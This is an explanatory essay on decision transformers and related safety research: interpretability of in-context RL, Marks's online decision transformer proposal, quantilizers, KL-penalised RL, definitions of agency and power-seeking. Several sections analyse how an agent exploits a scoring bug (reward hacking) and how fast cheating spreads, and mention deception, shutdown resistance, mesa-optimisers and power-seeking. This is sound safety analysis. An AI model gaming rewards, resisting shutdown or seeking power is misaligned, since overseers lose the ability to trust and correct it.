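Other transformers may work differently. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave three simple reinforcement learning tasks to Llama 3 70B, a language model trained only to predict the next token. They found internal signals that closely matched temporal-difference errors, the bracketed term in the learning rule given earlier. Altering those signals changed the model's value estimates, so the signals contributed to those estimates.

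*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) proves that a single simplified attention layer can carry out an exact temporal-difference update on the record in its context. It also proves that training finds the right weights if it starts close enough to them. But that training teaches the network to reproduce the update. A network trained only to predict good actions may instead learn a shortcut, such as relying on the angle to the goal.

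### Maps without a visible search

Solving ordinary mazes is closer to planning. In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) trained six-layer transformers on text listing a maze's open passages, followed by its start, end and shortest path. The two best models solved 96.6 and 94.3 per cent of the mazes. In both, attention heads in the first layer used one position in the sequence to store both squares that a passage connects, so that later layers could use them.

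The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a model's internal activity as a small number of active features. Some of these features corresponded to single passages. When the researchers switched on the feature for a passage that wasn't in the maze, the model often produced a path that fit the maze with that passage added. Switching features off was less effective. It never worked in one model, because the mazes with the extra passage were too long for that model to solve.

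These models therefore have an internal map that affects their route. The experiments didn't identify how the models turn the map into a route, so the models may search through alternatives or use a shortcut like the ones Fang and Rajan found.

### Telling the three descriptions apart from inside

A reward-seeking agent should contain some estimate of where its actions lead, and changing that estimate should change its choices. Bloom found no such estimate in the obstacle model. This is weak evidence against the model being a reward-seeking agent, because the task requires little looking ahead. Even the PPO agent that produced the recordings, which was trained on reward, could have avoided obstacles by the same reflex.

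Fang and Rajan's networks are much closer to such an agent. They work out the direction or the path to the reward anew in each task. If the exit of the earlier maze moved, such a network would go to the new exit as long as its record included a visit there. The networks learned this purely by predicting the best actions in many different tasks, whereas a decision transformer learns to predict whatever the recorded players did, usually in a single task. A transformer can evidently compute how to reach a goal, but whether it learns to do so depends heavily on the training data. Whether that amounts to agency depends on the definition, which is discussed later.

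If a model is a predictor of many agents, it should contain a variable that represents which agent is acting. Changing that variable while holding the target fixed should turn careful play into careless play. MemoryDT would be a natural place to look, since its data came from two versions of one player. Bloom noticed attention to earlier actions that might help identify which version the model was imitating, but didn't test this. Until someone isolates such a variable, we can only tell a predictor of many agents from a selective imitator by its behaviour.

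Failing to find a mechanism is also only weak evidence that the model lacks it, particularly when the researchers chose the model for its simplicity. Bloom saw no strong reason to expect the neat division of labour between the two heads to carry over to larger models.

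## The online decision transformer as a proposal for safer agents

Researchers can't yet identify a large network's goals by looking inside it, so another approach is to choose a training method that makes harmful behaviour unlikely from the start. A 2022 forum post suggested the *online decision transformer*, which first learns from recorded runs and then continues training on runs it generates itself.

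### Training on its own runs

Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022), in *Online Decision Transformer*, start with the usual training on recorded trajectories. In the online phase, they repeat four steps:

1. The software asks for twice the return an expert earns, and the model acts for one full run.
2. The software labels the run with the return it actually earned.
3. The new run replaces the oldest one in a store of past runs, which at first holds the best recorded runs.
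4. The model trains on the store for 300 updates, still by predicting actions.

Without the relabelling, which upside-down reinforcement learning also uses, performance soon levelled off at a poor level.

The original robot version gave a single action for each situation, so it would rarely have tried anything new. Zheng and colleagues made the model output a mean and a spread for each action, then sampled actions from that distribution. Training also keeps the entropy, a measure of this randomness, above a minimum on average over a sequence, though not necessarily at every step. *OnDeFog* (2026), which describes a later system built on the same design, explains that this lets the model experiment where mistakes do little harm and stay precise elsewhere.

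The online decision transformer's average score on eight walking datasets rose from 69.4 to 75.6 over 200,000 online steps. Implicit Q-learning started higher, at 74.0, but reached only 74.7. About 60 per cent of the online decision transformer's gain came from one Hopper dataset, where its score rose from 67.0 to 97.5. In a small ant maze, its success rate rose from 53 to 88.5 per cent.

The online decision transformer seems to need recorded data. *Do Transformer World Models Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2024) reports that one trained without such data did poorly on simple control problems, especially in longer runs. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) adds ordinary reinforcement learning updates to the online phase, which makes the method less purely imitative.

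The online phase also changed how the model responded to its target return. On Hopper, before online training, the achieved return rose with the target until it reached a ceiling. Afterward, the model scored well at almost any target. Zheng and colleagues explain that the model had probably settled on a single policy because its recent runs covered a narrow range of returns. A reward-seeking agent would also ignore low targets, but their explanation is simpler, since a decision transformer can earn high scores regardless of the target just by imitating its own good runs.

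### The argument for safety

In *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*, Sam Marks (2022) argues that an agent built to maximise a score may find a bizarre way to get it, while a decision transformer trained on human play should act like a human who scores well. He compares this to two ways of making a picture of a cat. Adjusting an image until a classifier gives it the highest possible "cat" score produces a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur. A *generative model*, which learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data, draws a normal cat instead.

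Human runs also reflect preferences that the score leaves out. If no recorded person knocks over a vase, the model is unlikely to do so, even if breaking vases doesn't lower the score. It also learns from records, so it doesn't need to break a vase to find out what happens. Marks expects such a model to discover fewer new strategies of any kind, including deception and resistance to shutdown.

This also means the model can't do much better than the best people in the data. Further training with ordinary reinforcement learning could remove that limit, but Marks thinks it would probably remove the safety benefits too. Training the model on its own runs is a compromise. New behaviour starts as a variation on human behaviour, and Marks hopes it spreads slowly enough for people to correct it.

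Marks calls the arguments "suggestive argument sketches" and limits the proposal to tasks where people can demonstrate a safe way of acting, even an incompetent one. Running a kitchen probably qualifies, but managing a smart power grid may not.

### How the request affects cheating

Marks describes three ways to ask for reward: request a fixed return, request a high percentile of past returns, or weight runs by the exponential of their reward. This choice can matter more than whether the model is a predictor.

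Suppose that 99 per cent of the recorded runs are honest and earn 1, while 1 per cent exploit a bug in the scoring and earn 10. An ideal predictor would then cheat at these rates:

| Request | Calculation | Runs that cheat |
|---|---|---|
| A return of 1 | No cheating run earned 1 | 0% |
| A run from the best 5 per cent | Cheating runs are 1 of the 5 percentage points | 20% |
| Runs weighted by e^reward | 0.01 × e¹⁰ ≈ 220.3, against 0.99 × e¹ ≈ 2.7 | 98.8% |
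| A return of 10 | Only cheating runs earned 10 | 100% |

With a fixed, modest target, the model resembles a *satisficer*, an agent that aims for a good enough result. This prevents cheating here, but the user has to know how much honest play can earn. If the expert earns 1, the usual request in the online decision transformer would be 2. No run earned that much, so the network's inductive bias would determine whether the model cheats.

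Sampling from the best 5 per cent makes the model a *quantilizer*, an idea that Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), announcing the work, illustrates the danger of maximising with a program that maximises its stock-market winnings with no regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer instead samples from the best fraction q of some trusted behaviour, so no run becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under that behaviour, or 20 times for the best 5 per cent. If cheating made up one recorded run in a million, the quantilizer would cheat at most once in 50,000 runs. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple.

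Marks favours this option but describes it in two ways that aren't equivalent. In this example, a model asked for the return at the 95th percentile, which is 1, never cheats, but a model asked for the return at the 99.5th percentile, which is 10, always does. The model stays within the limit of 1/q only if it samples from the whole top group.

The limit also depends on the model sampling whole runs. A reader of Marks's post warned that a series of individually humanlike actions can form a plan that no human would follow. If the software picked each action separately from the best 5 per cent, a run of three decisions could become 8,000 (20³) times as likely.

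### Exponential weighting and reinforcement learning

Weighting runs by the exponential of their reward gives the same result as a common form of reinforcement learning. In that method, developers train a model to earn reward but penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. If π₀(x) is the original probability of run x, r(x) is its reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the new policy π should maximise

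J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β D_KL(π ‖ π₀)

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence used earlier to measure incoherence. The exponentially weighted policy, here called ρ, is

ρ(x) = π₀(x) e^(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x) = β [ log ρ(x) − log π₀(x) + log Z ]

Substituting this into J cancels the terms with π₀ and leaves

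J(π) = β log Z − β D_KL(π ‖ ρ)

Z doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero when π equals ρ and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore exactly ρ.

In the cheating example with β = 1, leaving the model unchanged gives J = 1.09, always cheating gives 5.395, and cheating 98.8 per cent of the time gives the maximum, 5.407. The penalty hardly restrains cheating because it is small compared with the 9 extra points from cheating. With β = 2, the best policy cheats 48 per cent of the time, and with β = 10, only 2.4 per cent. Whether exponential weighting is much more aggressive than a quantilizer, as Marks says, depends on the size of the rewards relative to β.

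Korbak and colleagues (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the result as an application of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, and the exponential of the reward serves as the evidence. At the optimum, a model trained for reward and a predictor that reweights its runs behave identically, so the use of reinforcement learning doesn't by itself rule out describing the model as a predictor.

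Real training may not reach this optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance.

The equivalence also fails when chance affects the outcome. A comment on the post points out that weighting whole runs makes the model act as if it will be lucky. In the earlier gambling task, the safe action always earned 1, while the small gamble earned 1 or −6 with equal probability. If the recorded players chose equally between the two, weighting whole runs with β = 1 would make the model gamble 33 per cent of the time, because each winning gamble gets as much weight as a safe run. Reinforcement learning with the KL penalty would use the average rewards, 1 and −2.5, so the model would gamble only 3 per cent of the time.

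### How quickly cheating could spread

In the comments, Marks and a critic disagreed about what would happen if the recorded data contained no cheating but the model discovered the bug by accident during online training.

The critic argued that one success might completely change the model's behaviour. An animal that understands a maze can go straight to the food after finding it once in a new place, and a large model might likewise understand its environment well enough to adopt a new strategy after a single example.

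Marks replied that an online decision transformer learns how the agent behaved in past runs with a given return, not how best to obtain that return. If the agent cheated in one of 10,000 stored runs, the 5 per cent with the highest returns would consist of 499 honest runs and the cheating run. A model that always cheated would predict the 499 honest runs badly.

That is right for an ideal predictor's next step, but cheating can still take over within a few rounds. The figures below assume that the model fits the store perfectly, samples from the store's best 5 per cent, and produces enough new runs to refill the store between rounds. They also assume that cheating always earns more than honest play.

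| Runs in the store | Cheating after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from the model | 0.2% | 4% | 80% | 100% |
| Half from the model, half honest human runs | 0.2% | 2% | 20% | 100% |

In the first row, the model would produce about 20 cheating runs in its first 10,000 attempts and 400 in the next 10,000, so someone inspecting the runs might notice and react before cheating became normal. Marks hoped for a warning of this kind, and suggested keeping a fixed share of human data in the store, such as half. In the second row, this slows the spread of cheating but doesn't stop it. Cheating increases up to twentyfold in each round, so human runs would have to make up more than 95 per cent of the store before cheating began to die out.

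The quantilizer's guarantee depends on the behaviour it samples from, and *Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted source of behaviour would come from. During online training, the model gradually becomes that source. The earlier convergence result for repeated retraining raises the same concern, because a policy that learns to maximise reward will cheat if cheating earns the most reward.

Drift of this kind may have been limited in the experiments by Zheng and colleagues. The store for the walking robots held 1,000 runs, and 200,000 steps is only 200 runs if each lasts the full 1,000 steps. Most of the store could still have been recorded behaviour at the end, so the results are weak evidence about much longer online training.

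### Goal agnosticism

A model that cheats when asked for 10 points need not have cheating as a goal of its own, since it behaves honestly when asked for 1. *FAQ*, a forum post by the pseudonymous writer porby, subtitled "What the heck is goal agnosticism?", bases a safety argument on this distinction. A *goal-agnostic* system has no preferences about the outside world that hold regardless of its input. A random sample of its behaviour must also have a negligible chance of being that of a dangerous optimiser.

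To show why the second condition is necessary, porby imagines a machine with a two-position switch. In one position the machine does nothing, and in the other it tries to bring about the worst possible outcome and probably won't let anyone switch it back. The machine as a whole has no fixed goal, but it is obviously dangerous. A language model is like a machine whose switch has an enormous number of positions, very few of which produce such an agent.

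This applies the predictor-of-many-agents description to safety. The model can have no preferences about outcomes even while the agents it reproduces pursue them. porby accepts that conditioning a strong predictor on disastrous behaviour would lead to disaster, and so doesn't recommend using such a model as a satisficer or quantilizer when the target is badly specified, for example when exploiting a bug yields ten times as much reward as honest play.

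As in the earlier games, an indifferent predictor acts typically rather than optimally, so it stays close to ordinary behaviour if the requested outcome is common. If the outcome is rare, the behaviour that typically leads to it may be very unusual, as the request for 10 points shows.

Researchers could also test for goal agnosticism by comparing a predictor's probabilities with the true frequencies across many situations and looking for a consistent bias. A predictor that favoured some outcome for its own sake would have to make inaccurate predictions, for example by cheating in 2 per cent of runs where the data imply 1 per cent. Ordinary error could produce a bias too, so finding one would only be a reason to look further.

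A small bias would be hard to detect. Distinguishing a cheating rate of 1.1 per cent from one of 1 per cent takes about 40,000 runs, if a difference of two standard errors counts as detection. The test also can't cover situations that have no true frequencies.

Online training creates a more serious problem, because the model's predictions are then judged against its own runs. If the store comes to contain only runs that cheat, a model that always cheats predicts them perfectly and shows no bias. The test could therefore detect a goal that conflicts with accurate prediction, but not a harmful habit that the model has added to its own training data.

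### Unfamiliar situations and planning inside the network

A reader objected that such a model, like any behaviour clone, could behave wildly after one accidental step towards a vase that the people in the recordings always avoided. Marks answered that the image and language models of the time produced fairly normal output even when given gibberish, but he called this weak evidence. It is also easier to produce a normal-looking picture than to move safely beside a vase.

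Networks can also make equally accurate predictions by different methods. Marks gives the extreme example of a network that predicts people by planning three moves ahead in a humanlike model of the world. If it began to plan four moves ahead, this small internal change could alter its behaviour in ways people would find hard to anticipate.

Training might also produce a *mesa-optimiser*, a network that itself searches for ways to achieve some goal. If it predicted accurately during training only because doing so served that goal, it could behave differently later. Marks says that generative modelling doesn't solve this problem. Training on actions can produce computations that find routes to a goal, as in the small transformers described earlier, but researchers haven't shown that those networks have goals of their own.

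### Robots conditioned on advantage

By late 2025, the robotics company Physical Intelligence was using a related method on real robots. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, call it RECAP. Instead of a target return for the whole run, the model receives a label for its current actions. A second network estimates the value V of each situation, based on how many steps remain until the task succeeds. The *advantage* of an action measures how much better things went than that network expected:

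A = rewards over the next N steps + V(situation after N steps) − V(current situation)

During training, the model's input includes the text "Advantage: positive" if the advantage exceeds a threshold set for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When the trained model is used, the software always supplies the positive label. A failed run can contain actions labeled positive, so the robot can learn from the parts that went well.

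The robot then practises while people judge whether each attempt succeeded and sometimes take over to correct a mistake. Their corrections always receive the positive label. After each round, the developers retrain the original pre-trained model, rather than the latest version, on all the data collected so far. Amin and colleagues found that this helped prevent drift, although the robot's earlier runs remain in the data.

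Practice more than doubled the number of successful attempts per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. Amin and colleagues also compared RECAP with other methods trained on the same robot data for folding T-shirts and shorts. RECAP achieved far more successes per hour than PPO or advantage-weighted regression, which gives good actions more weight in training. The comparison covers only one task, and PPO normally learns from fresh data, so the result doesn't show that conditioning is better in general.

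The same network can also move further from typical behaviour through *guidance*. The software calculates

new π(a) ∝ π(a) × [ π(a | positive) / π(a) ]^w

where π(a) is the probability of an action without the label. When w is 1, this is ordinary conditioning. Suppose that an action makes up 20 per cent of the data and 40 per cent of the examples with a positive label. The model takes it 40 per cent of the time when w is 1, 64 per cent when w is 2, and 93 per cent when w is 4. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, found that performance reliably rose with more guidance. Amin and colleagues warn that too much of it can push the robot towards extreme, aggressive movements. A setting outside the network therefore determines how closely the robot keeps to what its data make typical.

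In April 2026, Ai, Amin and colleagues described the company's next model in *π0.7*. They trained it on good and bad runs labeled with their length, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. In use, the software sets the labels to a quality of 5, no mistakes, and a length at the 15th percentile for the task, which is fast but within the recorded range. The training data included runs by specialist robots trained with RECAP. The single general model matched their performance, and removing the labels made it slower and less reliable. Physical Intelligence opened its latest models to outside users in a test release in October 2026.

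Other developers have adopted variants. *GigaBrain-0.5M∗* (2026) conditions a robot on values and future states predicted by a model of the world, and *ALIGN* (2026) trains a network to predict the label directly. *Learning to Fold* (2026), on a prizewinning laundry robot, observes that conditioning and reweighting only shift probability towards good actions the robot already produces. Marks hoped this property would make agents safer, but in this case it left a robot trained on clean demonstrations with few good actions to choose from when something went wrong. *RePO-VLA* (2026) deals with unfamiliar situations by deliberately causing slips and displacing objects, then recording how people correct these problems.

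### What these results say about the proposal

Marks proposed experiments on safety and performance. In small simulated worlds, people would demonstrate a task without using an available cheat, and researchers would measure when an online model discovered the cheat and how quickly the cheat spread. A second experiment would use a known bug in the Atari game Qbert that gives unlimited points. A third would train models to write summaries that score well with a fixed, imperfect judge. Each experiment would compare the online model with other methods, including reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

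The robot results are mainly evidence about performance. They show that conditioning on good outcomes and retraining on the model's own runs can produce useful robots, so this kind of training could be competitive. But those robots were given ambitious targets, and deliberately modest ones seem to hurt performance. Zheng and colleagues' model did worse when the target was a percentile of past returns than when it was twice the expert's return, and lower percentiles gave worse results than higher ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise predicts that limiting how strongly an agent optimises would reduce performance too much to be a worthwhile safeguard.

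The robot result most relevant to safety comes from a test in which a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if the collar faced up. The robot often failed at first. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, with no new demonstrations or corrections, it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. People wanted this change, but it shows that a habit can change quickly when the labels favour the change. People judged every attempt, so they could have marked a shortcut as a failure if they had noticed it. An automatic score with a bug would have rewarded the shortcut.

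## Applying definitions of agency to a decision transformer

The laundry robot described earlier began folding shirts collar-up because people had marked that result as a success. The consequences of its actions had changed its behaviour, but its network still only predicted actions. Whether such a system counts as an agent depends on the definition of agency and on how much of the system one considers.

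Three formal definitions of agency classify a decision transformer differently. All three draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that ascribing goals to something is justified when doing so helps predict its behavior. The gambling task of Paster and colleagues is simple enough to apply each definition exactly. The safe action pays 1, the small gamble pays 1 or −6 with equal chance, and the large gamble loses about 5 on average and never pays exactly 1. An ideal predictor trained on random play and asked for a return of 1 takes the small gamble a third of the time.

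### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A *device* follows a rule that maps each situation directly to an action, while an *agent* picks actions that serve a goal. If both are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the observed actions averaged over a list of possible goals, and M_device is the same probability averaged over possible rules. Real agents make mistakes, so the modeled agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action otherwise, and the result is averaged over all values of ε.

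Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with coloured balloons. The agent explanation fitted over 900 times better when the triangle went straight to a balloon, and the device explanation fitted over 200 million times better when it ran in circles. A triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was still classified as an agent.

For the gambling task, with one goal on the list and k best choices in T rounds, the two quantities are

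M_agent = (1/2)^(T−k) / [ (T + 1) × C(T, k) ]

M_device = 2 × n₁! × n₂! × n₃! / (T + 2)!

where C(T, k) is the number of ways to choose k rounds out of T, and n₁, n₂ and n₃ count how often the model took each action. Thirty rounds would typically give these results:

| Behaviour in 30 rounds | Goal on the list | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor asked for 1: 20 safe actions, 10 small gambles | Highest average return | 1.5% |
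| Any model that always plays safe | Highest average return | 94% |
| Predictor asked for −6: 30 small gambles | Highest average return | Almost 0 |
| Predictor asked for −6: 30 small gambles | A return of exactly −6 | 94% |

The device explanation wins in the first row because the model's mistakes follow a pattern. An agent that erred at random a third of the time would sometimes take the large gamble, and this model never does. The last two rows describe identical behaviour, so their classification depends entirely on which goals were listed.

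A fairer goal might be to earn whatever return the user requests. Suppose the model plays 30 rounds at each of three targets: 1, −6 and the large gamble's winning payout. It makes the best choice in 80 of the 90 rounds, but the device explanation fits about 145 times better than the agent explanation because all ten mistakes occur at the same target. A model that made the best choice every time would count as an agent by more than a million to one.

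This definition doesn't depend on what happens inside the system. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which can play well without searching ahead. Saying that it wants to win is far shorter than fully describing its weights. A decision transformer can therefore still count as an agent under this definition, even though it does no explicit search. But a clone of players who always pressed the safe button would also score 94 per cent, even if the players chose that button only because it was nearest.

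### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) criticises the earlier definition for counting such accidents as agency. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water perfectly, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. In its example, a mouse on ice steps towards some cheese and occasionally slips the other way. If the mouse learned that the ice now made it slip most of the time, it would step away from the cheese so that it would usually slip towards it.

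Their procedure separates variables, such as the action and the payout, from the *mechanisms* that determine them, here the policy and the payoff table. For the gambling task, it amounts to this:

1. Measure how often the model gambles at a fixed target.
2. Change the payoff table, let the system respond by whatever means it has, and measure again. An agent's policy should change.
3. Pay everyone from the same lottery whatever they choose, then change the lottery. An agent should no longer respond, because its choice has no effect.

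Suppose that the system can respond through new recordings and retraining, and that the recorded players still choose at random. If the small gamble pays 1 with probability p, the retrained model, asked for 1, takes it with probability

(1/3 × p) / (1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × p) = p / (1 + p)

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 therefore raises the gambling rate from 33 to 47 per cent, as step 2 requires. In step 3, all three actions are equally likely to yield 1, so the model takes each a third of the time regardless of the lottery, and passes this step too.

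The size of the loss doesn't appear in the formula, however. Altering the payoffs in other ways shows how far the retrained predictor is from maximising. The figures are the rates at which each system takes the small gamble:

| Payoffs | Predictor asked for 1 | Agent aiming for exactly 1 | Maximiser of average return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| The loss is 600 instead of 6 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
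| The loss of 6 becomes a gain of 6 | 33% | 0% | 100% |
| The safe action pays 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

A perfect maximiser avoids the gamble even when the loss is 6, so the second row doesn't distinguish it from an agent that aims for exactly 1. A less strict maximiser, with the KL penalty described earlier and β = 1, would gamble 3 per cent of the time when the loss is 6 and practically never when it is 600. The third row is a better test, because the gamble is now worth 3.5 on average and the predictor still takes it only a third of the time. In the last row, raising the reward for the safe action makes the predictor stop choosing it.

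Kenton and colleagues' procedure would label the payout as something the retrained system values, even though the system treats losing 6 and losing 600 alike. Their proof that the labels are correct assumes that agents maximise average utility. Without that assumption, passing their test shows only that consequences shape the policy.

If the weights are frozen, the predictor gambles 33 per cent of the time in every row and fails the test. Kenton and colleagues say the same of a thermostat, which wouldn't adapt if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Most policies trained by ordinary reinforcement learning fail too, since they stop adapting when training ends. In such cases, Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent. Their definition separates frozen systems from adapting ones, but not decision transformers from value-based methods. Transformers that learn a new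 task from a record in their context are an exception, because they can adapt while their weights stay fixed.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no verdict with a score, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). It measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. For a single decision among n actions, the score of a policy π is

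MEG(π) = max over β of E_π[ log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n) ]

π_β(a | s) = e^(β × U(s, a)) / Σ e^(β × U(s, b)), summed over actions b

U(s, a) is the average utility of action a in situation s, and E_π is the average over what the system actually does. β describes how reliably the imagined agent pursues the utility. The agent chooses at random when β is 0 and almost always takes the best action when β is large. For decisions in sequence, the calculation also accounts for later choices and adds up the scores.

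In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, while one that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the maximum for two options.

If we ignore the large gamble for now, the predictor conditioned on a return of 1 chooses the safe option two thirds of the time. With return as the utility, it scores 0.06 out of a possible 0.69. Raising the loss to 600 doesn't change the score, because multiplying a utility by a constant only changes the best-fitting β. Turning the loss into a gain of 6 also leaves the score at 0.06, even though the model now usually picks the worse option, because β can be negative. A system that reliably minimises a utility therefore counts as just as goal-directed as one that reliably maximises it. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such systems a negative score instead.

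This matters a lot at low targets. With a target of −6, the predictor always gambles, so it gets the full score of 0.69 as a perfect minimiser of return. Adding back the large gamble raises the score at a target of 1 to about 0.34 out of a possible 1.10, because the predictor never takes that gamble, which is the worst action. But it avoids the gamble only because the gamble never pays exactly 1, not because of the expected loss.

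MacDermott and colleagues point out that for systems that take instructions, the utility has to include the instruction. Suppose the utility is 1 if the return equals the target and 0 otherwise, and the user asks for 1 and −6 equally often. With two actions, the predictor scores 0.24 per decision, compared with 0.06 if the utility is the return. "It tries to earn what the user asked for" is therefore a better description than "it tries to earn a lot", but 0.24 is still far below the 0.69 that an agent would score if it always made the best choice for the request.

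One can also search over all utility functions instead of specifying one in advance. In a game this small, some function of the target and return will fit any policy perfectly, so the score only measures how far the model is from choosing at random. The search is more informative in larger environments, where a utility function over outcomes has to explain many decisions at once.

Even there, a high score may not identify the goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if actions affect one variable only through another, a system scores at least as high for the intermediate variable as for the final one. In the maze, moves affect reward only through the squares the runner visits, so a model that seemed to pursue reward would seem to pursue those squares at least as strongly. Moving the exit would distinguish between these two goals, but the score describes behaviour only in the conditions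 where it was measured. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might reveal which goals persist after such changes.

### Which system is being classified

"The decision transformer" can mean three things. The first is the weights alone, which are a function from targets and histories to action probabilities. This function favours no particular return, which is roughly what goal agnosticism means. The second is the weights with a fixed target, which are a policy whose apparent goal varies with the target, as the calculations above show. The third is the whole loop, including whoever collects the data, retrains the network and sets the target.

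Suppose that after each change in payoffs, someone retrains the model, tries every return in the data as a target and keeps the one with the highest average result. The loop then behaves as follows, assuming that the large gamble never pays 6 or 2:

| Payoffs | Best target | What the model does | Average return | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | Takes the small gamble a third of the time | −0.17 | 1 |
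| Loss of 600 | The large gamble's winning payout | Always takes the large gamble | About −5 | 1 |
| Gain of 6 instead of a loss | 6 | Always takes the small gamble | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe action pays 2 | 2 | Always plays safe | 2 | 2 |

Unlike the model with a fixed target, the loop reacts to the size of the loss. At a target of 1, the average return would now be about −99, so the person switches to a target that produces the large gamble. Playing safe would be far better, but no target reliably produces that behaviour. The person pursues reward, but the predictor limits which policies they can choose.

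The network can look like an agent if the analysis leaves out the user who sets its target. Kenton and colleagues warn that their labels depend on which variables are included, and that if a real decision is missing, the procedure may label its effects as decisions. Suppose the weights are frozen and the user changes the target whenever the payoffs change. Someone who records only payoffs and actions will see the network's actions adapt to their consequences. Including the target as a variable shows that the adaptation comes from the user.

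### When the prompt carries the change

A language model's prompt can have a similar influence to a target return. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as

(actual return − random return) / (return with full use of the model's capabilities − random return)

They estimate the capabilities from separate subtasks. In one test, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to build the tallest two-block tower after taking noisy measurements of the blocks. Telling it to "really go for it" improved its performance, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made its performance worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model fell well short of what its measuring ability allowed.

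If full use of its capabilities means always playing safe, the ideal predictor in the gambling task scores 0.63 on the same scale when its target return is 1, and about −0.9 when the target is the large gamble's winning payout. The target return therefore affects its score much more than encouragement affected Gemini's, as expected, since the purpose of that input is to select good or bad behaviour.

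A prompt can also describe new consequences of a frozen model's actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) placed the language model GPT-OSS-20B in grid worlds described in text. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model fetched the key in every run. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

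By Kenton and colleagues' standard, the fall from 100 to 17 per cent is evidence of agency without retraining. The remaining 17 per cent looks more like a habit, perhaps from training text in which keys are worth collecting, though the experiment didn't trace its source. Rotating or reflecting the grids did not significantly affect performance, so the model wasn't simply relying on familiar layouts. Arghal and colleagues argue for combining behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal representations.

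### Retargetability and power

Much of the concern about agents is that they might seek power, for example by gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, because power helps with many goals. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that a version of this argument can apply to systems that don't maximise anything.

Suppose a decision procedure has an adjustable setting θ, such as a list of rewards, and f(X | θ) is the probability that it ends up in a set of outcomes X. It is *retargetable* from A to B if some fixed rearrangement φ of the setting turns every preference for A into a preference for B:

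if f(A | θ) > f(B | θ), then f(B | φθ) > f(A | φθ)

Each setting that favours A then has a partner that favours B. So among all the rearrangements of any setting, at least as many favour B as favour A. If n rearrangements each turn a setting that favours A into one that favours B, and they always lead to different settings, at least n times as many favour B as favour A.

One example is a Pac-Man player who can die at once or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes, and a reward maximiser survives in four of them. Survival counts as power here because it keeps more options open. Satisficers, quantilizers and even systems that minimise reward show the same tendency.

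For a decision transformer, the setting could be the target return. The grid-world model walked into obstacles when given a target of −1 but survived at targets of 0 and 0.90, so two of its three working targets led to survival. This technically meets the definition but predicts little, because users don't choose targets at random.

The reward used to label the recordings before retraining is the more relevant setting. In a predictable game, an ideal predictor prompted with the highest recorded return always achieves it. If the recorded players sometimes reached each of the three Pac-Man outcomes, the predictor would behave like a maximiser and survive under four of the six reward assignments. If every recorded player had died immediately, no choice of rewards could make it survive. Turner and Tadepalli describe a similar limit in the game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an older reinforcement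 learning program never learned to leave the first room, so changing the rewards couldn't send it elsewhere.

Asking for a modest return can reverse the tendency. Suppose 98 per cent of the recorded players died at once and 1 per cent reached each fruit, and the user asks for a return of at least 5. Death earns at least 5 under four of the six reward assignments. In those four, the predictor dies about 99 per cent of the time, because most recorded players who met the request had died. Turner and Tadepalli's results for satisficers and quantilizers don't cover this case, since they assume that the system starts from a uniform choice among outcomes, whereas a decision transformer starts from how often the recorded players reached each outcome.

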